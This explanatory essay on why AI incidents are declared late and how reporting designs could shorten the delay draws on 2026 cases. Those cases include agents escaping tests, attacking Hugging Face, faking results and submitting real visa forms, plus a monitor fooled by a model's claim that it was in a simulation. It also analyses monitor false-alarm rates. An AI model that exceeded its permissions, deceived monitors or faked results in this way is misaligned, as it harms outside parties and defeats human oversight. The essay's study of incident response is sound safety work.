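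The threat of a lawsuit can either discourage or encourage disclosure. According to one study, litigation is probably the main reason companies hide attacks, since lawsuits almost always follow disclosure. Yet technology companies, which the study classed as facing a high risk of litigation, were more likely to disclose, perhaps because getting caught hiding an attack would do them more harm. Companies with more analysts following them and those with stronger governance also disclosed more.

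Clear rules seem to help too. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it when state law plainly required a report than when disclosure depended on their own judgement. Much of AI incident reporting still depends on such judgement, including about whether a model's deception has increased catastrophic risk.

These findings apply only partly to AI companies. A company without publicly traded shares has no daily share price to protect, although it still needs investors and customers. The managers in the cyberattack study also knew about the attacks already, so the study helps explain delays between declaring an incident and publishing it. Much of the delay in the AI cases came before anyone had declared an incident.

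Some of the 2026 cases fit the 40% estimate better than others. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' use of the German wiki only after outside researchers had published their findings, as the study would predict. It disclosed its role at Hugging Face within a day of finding it, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. Anthropic, however, publicly disclosed its first three break-ins six days after identifying them, when outsiders seemed unlikely to trace them to Claude, so it probably had reasons to disclose beyond the chance of exposure.

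### Deadlines that reward not looking

A legal reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. If it searches millions of transcripts, it may find several incidents that it has to report within days. It can avoid those deadlines by not searching, at least until somebody else finds the harm.

No public evidence shows that this incentive has led an AI company to avoid a search, and Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after finding four break-ins. But outsiders would have trouble telling if a company had avoided one. The incentive is also strongest at companies with poor monitoring, because a company with good monitors will discover most incidents whether it wants to or not.

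### Events that fit no team's category

Unclear responsibility can also delay a declaration, even when every team is doing its job properly. At OpenAI in 2026, the agents' secret messages could look like reward hacking, and the takeover of the package store could look like a software flaw. The posts on the German wiki were hardly a security matter.

Splitting the evidence between teams delays a declaration even if each team judges its own share correctly. Suppose an event starts with a 0.5% chance of being serious, and two teams each hold one independent clue that multiplies the odds by four. Each team puts the probability at about 2%, below the engineer's threshold of 2.5%, so neither declares an incident. A team with both clues would put it at about 7% and declare one immediately.

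If OpenAI's responders on 27 June did not know what another team had seen a month earlier, each group may have had too little evidence to act, even though the company as a whole had enough.

A response plan may not prevent delays if nobody has practised it. The Future Society's experts thought many organisations had incident plans they had never tested, and staff who had forgotten their training or never had any. They also warned that people lose critical time in a crisis when it is unclear who has authority.

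### Strange behaviour that comes to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the US space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. But the shuttles came back safely, and engineers gradually came to accept more damage. Vaughan concluded that they had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly.

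In AI development, the equivalent would be a model that keeps breaking small rules without causing much harm. On 8 May 2026, an agent given an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. A researcher who had seen hundreds of models cheat on their tasks might not have found either event alarming.

That reaction is partly reasonable, because a long run of harmless cases is evidence that the next one will be harmless too, but the evidence is weaker than it feels. If each odd event has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, there is a 36% chance that 20 in a row will cause none. Earlier cases also involved earlier models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open, so harmless attempts by less practised agents were a poor guide to how the trained ones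 would behave.

Vaughan's account fits OpenAI imperfectly. NASA's engineers examined the damaged seals and formally accepted the risk, but OpenAI pieced together many of the events of May and June only afterwards, so its staff could not have become used to that behaviour as it happened. The account fits Anthropic better, since the company admitted that human reviewers had dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

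More such warnings are likely. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. As the count rises, people may come to see each new case as normal agent behavior rather than an incident.

### Fear of reprisal

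An employee who raises an alarm would personally suffer almost none of the harm it might prevent. If speaking up carries a 1% chance of losing a job worth $500,000, the expected personal cost is $5,000, and the personal benefit may be nothing. The employee may speak up anyway out of conscience, but will be less likely to after seeing colleagues lose their jobs for it.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact during its review. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Wang was a programme manager.

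OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

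The researchers dispute this. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies dated by its publication on 8 October, answer the accusations they had heard:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. The letter maintains that he tried to follow the company's policies while it was still writing them.
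- **Wang** says that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter describes him as consulting his managers and removing sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

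The three also deny leaking information to a news site about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

The two sides mainly disagree over whether the rules were clear, which outsiders cannot judge without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to make a product safer. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing details about former employees.

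If OpenAI is right, staff can safely work with outsiders as long as they follow the procedures. A company has good reason to enforce such procedures, because an investigation like METR's may involve unfixed security flaws and victims' private data. But if the researchers are right, an employee can lose their job over how they did approved work with an outside group. Cautious colleagues would then ask for written permission before every exchange or let lawyers handle the communication, so outside investigators would get less information and get it later.

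Staff may become more cautious whichever account is true, because they act on what they believe about the risk. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but they wrote this after leaving the company, and nobody has published figures on whether staff have raised fewer concerns since the dismissals. The dismissals came too late to explain the delays of May to July, and none of the three claims that OpenAI punished them for declaring an incident.

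The dispute reached Congress later that month, when twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

### Good reasons to wait

Early reports are often wrong. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people at first believed one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that METR's review later put the number at about 700. OpenAI also misjudged the agents' motive, and Anthropic misjudged how far Claude was at fault. A false report can send victims looking for the wrong problem, and many people who read it will never see the correction.

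One remedy is to correct the report openly. OpenAI labelled its first findings preliminary and later added dated updates. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post by Dubach, argues that such changes do not mean public reporting failed, but that changing the claims silently would be a failure. Open correction works for an error about motive, but an announcement that wrongly blames a company may do damage that later updates cannot repair.

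Publication can also expose victims, which is partly why Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October report. After OpenAI's agents posted users' images at unlisted links, naming the sites before the images were gone could have encouraged strangers to look for them.

Technical details can also help attackers. On 6 July, OpenAI privately told JFrog about the flaw that agents had used to take over the package store. Hugging Face published a detailed account of the attack on its systems on 28 July. Willison (2026) noted that day in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws, while OpenAI had not yet fully explained how its agents had escaped. By then the public had known about the break-in for 12 days, so withholding some details did not require keeping the whole event secret.

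These are mostly reasons to delay publication or to leave details out of it. A company can declare an incident internally, and often warn the victims, without telling attackers anything. The best reason to delay the declaration itself is that a quick check might show nothing is wrong.

In the engineer's case, suppose an hour of checking would show whether the alarm is real, and a tenth of the $20 million of harm would happen during that hour. Pausing immediately costs $500,000 whether or not the alarm is real. Checking first costs nothing if the alarm is false and $2.5 million if it is real, because the engineer then has to pause anyway after $2 million of harm. At a 5% probability that the alarm is real, the expected cost of checking first is $125,000, so the engineer should check first. Pausing immediately becomes cheaper only if more than about 47% of the harm would happen within the hour.

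That calculation depends on the check taking an hour, so an engineer who checks first also has to decide when to stop. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and the agents kept doing damage in the meantime.

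## Designs that shorten the delay

A company can decide in advance how long an engineer may spend checking an alarm, and what happens when that time runs out. Such a rule shortens the gap between first signal and declaration. Other designs work on other gaps, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside AI:

| Design | Gap it shortens | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic triggers | First signal to declaration, often also to containment | Tests of monitors on known break-ins | Interrupted work |
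| Letting anyone declare | First signal to declaration | Software operators' experience | Some needless responses |
| Scanning transcripts | Onset to first signal | Anthropic's searches in 2026 | False alarms |
| Short first reports | Declaration to notification | Wide use in EU law, with no measured effect | Early errors |
| Near-miss reporting | Onset to first signal, since a warning can come before any harm | Aviation and healthcare | Many more reports |
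| A clock that starts when a company should have known | First signal to declaration | Use in US health and aviation rules, with no measured effect | Disputes about dates |
| Protection for people who report | First signal to declaration | Volume of aviation reports | Some rule-breakers avoid a penalty |
| Deciders outside the company | First signal to declaration, and declaration to publication | Transport accident investigations | Staff, access and independence |

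### Triggers and wide authority

An automatic trigger declares an incident as soon as a preset condition occurs, so nobody has to judge whether the event is serious. If OpenAI had classed any unauthorised movement by an agent through its network as an incident, it would have declared one on 27 June 2026, when staff traced the alert to a test, instead of on 5 July.

The condition has to be something the company can observe, and the company often can't observe confirmed harm. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest choosing a measurable substitute beforehand for a legal test that is hard to apply under time pressure, and trying the substitute on realistic cases.

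In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance containing a definition that could be used in a trigger. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an attacker who directed the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page.

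One of the cases Anthropic disclosed that month seems to fit. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, so none would have counted as an incident under a rule based on harm, but the first could have counted under a rule based on control.

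Deciding what counts as "significant" still takes judgement, so a company would have to turn the definition into a list of specific events, such as sending any form to a government website during a test. Because every list has gaps, the company also needs people who are authorised to declare an incident for reasons not on the list.

PagerDuty gives every employee that authority and reports few false alarms. Needless declarations are also cheap compared with a missed attack.

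Downgrading an incident has to be easy too, or people will hesitate to declare one. But staff can downgrade a real attack, as OpenAI's responders in effect did on 27 June. A safer rule would let the person leading the response close an incident within minutes, but only after recording who had permitted the activity.

### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Triggers take effect, and employees can act, only after a person or a monitoring system has noticed something. Live scanning of transcripts can cut the time from onset to first signal from months to minutes. Retrospective scanning finds what live monitors missed, as Anthropic's did, but only after the harm has occurred. A person has to review what either kind of scan flags, and most flags will be wrong because serious events are so rare.

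Suppose one run in 100,000 is serious. A monitor catches 99% of serious runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In ten million runs, it catches 99 of the 100 serious ones and also flags 99,999 harmless ones. That is about 1,010 false alarms for each true one, so any given flag has only a 0.1% chance of being right. The general rule is:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of serious runs flagged ÷ share of harmless runs flagged)

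Here, a flag raises the odds that a run is serious by a factor of 99, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Catching every serious run would barely change these odds, but cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would reduce false alarms tenfold.

A second review stage helps much more, provided it makes different mistakes from the first:

| Stage | Serious runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | False alarms for each true one |
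|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 99 | 99,999 | 1,010 |
| Second monitor, equally accurate and independent | 98 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Second monitor that wrongly confirms half of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 50,000 | 510 |

If each flag takes ten minutes to check, reviewing the first monitor's output would take about 16,700 hours, or eight people working full time for a year. Adding an independent second stage would cut this to 183 hours, but the system would miss one more attack, and the second stage would itself take some time.

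Two monitors are hard to make independent if they read the same text. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted a model's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated, and a second monitor reading the same transcript might well accept it too. A second stage that checked network records instead would not depend on what the model wrote.

The two stages can also justify different responses. If an attack would do $20 million of harm and a single flag has a 0.1% chance of being right, the expected harm is about $20,000. That justifies automatically stopping one run, which might cost a few dollars, but not pausing a whole test at a cost of $500,000. After two independent flags the chance is about 9%, so the expected harm rises to about $1.8 million and pausing the whole test is worthwhile.

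### Ignored alerts and swamped regulators

The two-stage monitor's ten false alarms for each true one may still be too many. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from 77 intensive care beds. Nurses could hear about 187 of these per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false, or about eight for each true one, which is slightly better than the two-stage monitor would do.

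In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) used video to time how quickly nurses responded to alarms. Nurses took longer to respond when more alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. Busy shifts may explain part of this, but the pattern is consistent with alarm fatigue.

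Reviewers at an AI company could also tire of false alarms. Sidhu and colleagues warn that checking alerts will take more work as AI systems and their monitors grow, and human reviewers at Anthropic have already dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments. Automatic stops avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on a reviewer's attention, but somebody still has to decide when to restart.

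Regulators can also receive too many reports. In September 2018, four months after GDPR took effect, the UK's data protection regulator said it was receiving about 500 calls a week about breaches, and that roughly a third concerned events that did not need to be reported. Firms facing large fines had good reason to report doubtful cases. An AI law with heavy penalties and a vague threshold would probably have the same effect.

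Asking for less information in each report is more promising than raising the threshold. A higher threshold brings back the original problem, as California's law shows.

### Short first reports

A staged scheme requires a few facts quickly and the rest later. OpenAI could have described the events of 27 June in four lines giving the date, the system, what the agents had done and whether they were still doing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests matching the amount of documentation to an incident's severity, so most reports would take little work.

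Early reports will contain errors, but correcting a report to a regulator is easier than undoing a public announcement. The larger weakness is that staged reports shorten only the time after someone declares an incident. They might have removed most of the nine days that Anthropic took to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip, but not the 72 days before anyone at Anthropic found it.

### Near misses, and two ways to collect them

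Near misses can give a warning before anyone is harmed, and they are far more common than serious harm. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If AI is similar, a law that covers only harm would miss nearly all the warnings, but including near misses could bring in up to 300 times as many reports.

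AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends making these reports compulsory and including events during training, evaluation and internal use. Under that rule, OpenAI's internal team might have had to report the forbidden internet access it saw in May. The US guidance of October 2026 also covers near misses, but reporting them is voluntary.

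Wei and Heim's framework helps with that choice. They compare reporting systems on seven features:

- the purpose, which may be learning or holding somebody accountable;
- who sends and receives reports;
- whether the incidents concern safety, security or rights;
- how far the risk has developed, from a hazard to actual harm;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who learns the reporter's identity;
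- what the recipient does next.

They applied this to nine US industries and found that few systems manage both learning and accountability. People who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, while a system that never punishes cannot hold anyone to account. A government that wants both may need separate systems:

| Scheme | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, closed to the public | California's SB 53 | Reaches companies that would rather stay silent | Outsiders cannot check who complied |
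| Compulsory and public | The SEC's rule on cyberattacks | Investors and victims can read the report | Companies have more reason to write cautiously |
| Voluntary and confidential | Aviation's reporting system | Collects candid accounts of near misses | Fails if companies stay away |
| Voluntary and public | AI Incident Database | Needs no company's consent | Has little inside evidence |

There is some evidence that mandatory reporting works. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

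Voluntary reporting alone tends to leave gaps. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They recommend mandatory reports for some events, voluntary reports for others, and a channel for the public to report incidents.

A voluntary channel would suit near misses better than serious harm, because near misses are numerous and hard to define. Agreeing on a definition could also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later the US still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

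### Aviation's promise not to punish

The best-tested voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began with a near miss in 1974. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that an airline crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and narrowly cleared a mountain. The airline warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, on 1 December, another airline's crew, on TWA Flight 514, made the same mistake at the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone aboard.

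ASRS opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can report a problem to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does. NASA removes names before it shares a report with the FAA, unless the report describes a crime or an accident. If a reporter has broken a flying rule, the FAA may still record a violation, but under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

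- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they "became aware or should have been aware" of it.

The third and fourth conditions stop people from using a report as a permanent excuse or waiting to see whether they get caught. The exclusion of accidents matters most for AI. A similar rule could have protected OpenAI if it had reported its agents' forbidden internet access in May, but not if it had reported only the July break-in. Companies would then have a reason to report an event while it was still a near miss.

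ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and averaged 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It has received more than 2.3 million in total. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and decide how much attention it needs. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 safety alerts, or one for every 246 reports.

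A public body can therefore handle thousands of minor reports if it has experts to sort them. But five working days would be far too slow if an agent were attacking somebody. An AI version of ASRS would help other companies learn of a weakness, but it would not replace an on-call team.

The number of reports does not measure how many accidents ASRS has prevented, which NASA acknowledges nobody can know. NASA also warns users of *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. The model has failed in the US railway industry, where Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies joined a copy of ASRS, also run by NASA, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

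AI companies might stay away too, because competition gives them reasons to keep failures private and a detailed report could help someone sue them. Hoefer notes that the most useful facts, such as what engineers knew and when, are also the most useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. GovAI recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

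Individual staff at AI companies need protection from their employers. The FAA can promise not to suspend the licence of a pilot who reports an incident, but an AI researcher fears losing a job. A regulator's promise would therefore have to bind the employer too, and the employer could still cite another reason for a dismissal, as the dispute over OpenAI's three safety researchers shows. Confidential reports would protect staff better, although at a small company the details alone might identify the sender.

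### When the warnings reach somebody who does nothing

Collecting reports of near misses does not oblige anyone to act on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration already had data showing repeated close encounters there and had not acted in time.

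The magazine *Flying* reports more than 15,000 close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near Reagan National Airport (DCA) between October 2021 and December 2024, of which 85 were extremely close. The FAA could easily have sorted out those 85 serious cases. After one airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

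ASRS also did not stop people from fearing reprisals. A witness told the NTSB that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*.

An AI scheme could reduce this risk by requiring a named official to answer each serious warning in writing by a deadline. The official could answer that no action is necessary, but would have to sign that answer.

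### A clock that starts when a company should have known

The "should have been aware" test in the FAA's rule could also apply to companies. AOPA's *Time to file a NASA report* explains that the FAA used to count the 10 days from the flight, which was hard on pilots who learned of a mistake later. The current test is fairer to them but doesn't give extra time to anyone who missed an obvious mistake.

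US health privacy rules under HIPAA already set this kind of clock for data breaches. A hospital counts as knowing of a breach from the first day that any staff member, other than the person who committed it, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The rules therefore specify whose knowledge matters, which GDPR leaves open. Under the same test, the invented retailer's clock would probably have started on 3 March, when a customer complained to a support worker, rather than on 23 March.

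If a 10-day reporting limit had run from 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' behaviour by 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The deadline would have been 30 July if the limit had run from the day OpenAI found the link. Starting the limit earlier also gives companies less reason to avoid investigating.

But regulators would judge with hindsight what a company should have noticed, and companies might respond by reporting every oddity or by keeping fewer records. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear that documents will be used against them in court. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve would help with that. A law could reduce the uncertainty by listing the facts that trigger the reporting deadline, such as a staff member tracing an attack on any system to the company's model.

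### Deciders outside the company

Someone outside the company could make the decision. Security researchers already do this for software flaws. Project Zero, for example, publishes on its own deadline whether or not the software's maker agrees. For AI systems, proposals include outside evaluators who work inside the companies and a public board that investigates afterwards.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside AI companies. The previous month, Baird (2026) had called for such a requirement to take effect immediately in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. OpenAI has backed mandatory outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but reviewing a model is different from having someone present when an alert arrives.

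An evaluator who had received the same alerts as OpenAI's staff on 27 June could have disputed their advice that day, whereas METR's reviewers arrived after the attack. The evaluator would also have had no launch date or research budget to protect. But nobody has tested how much time this design would save, and an evaluator who depends on a company for access may become reluctant to challenge it. METR has acknowledged this pressure in its own work.

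Much would depend on the evaluator's powers. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed US framework in which a federal body would test models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if the tests ran late. An evaluator inside a company might likewise produce warnings that managers were free to ignore. A modest solution would be to let the evaluator declare an incident, which imposes little burden, and leave the decision to pause with the company unless the law sets a rule. The declaration would at least start any deadlines tied to an incident and put the company's reasons on record.

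Declaring incidents at any hour would require a rota of evaluators at each company with access to its most valuable secrets. Software could do some of the routine work by automatically sending selected alerts to an outside body. In 2024, Dixon and Frase recommended exploring automated data collection, though mainly to improve the information in reports.

Dixon and Frase also proposed an independent agency that would act later, investigating the root causes of serious AI incidents. In September 2026, experts called for a federal agency of this kind after agents had escaped from tests, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but that EU rules do not require an independent investigation even when a company reports an incident.

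The NTSB took almost a year to reach its findings on the Washington collision, so a similar board for AI would not help contain an incident. It could still shorten the time to a reliable public account, which may otherwise never appear. Wei and Heim attribute part of the NTSB's success to its lack of regulatory power, because companies cooperate more readily with an investigator that cannot punish them. The drawback is that the FAA can decline the NTSB's recommendations.

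A board could also investigate how staff made their decisions, which METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI did not cover. With the power to require testimony, it could ask who gave the advice of 27 June, who received it and what they knew about the events of May.
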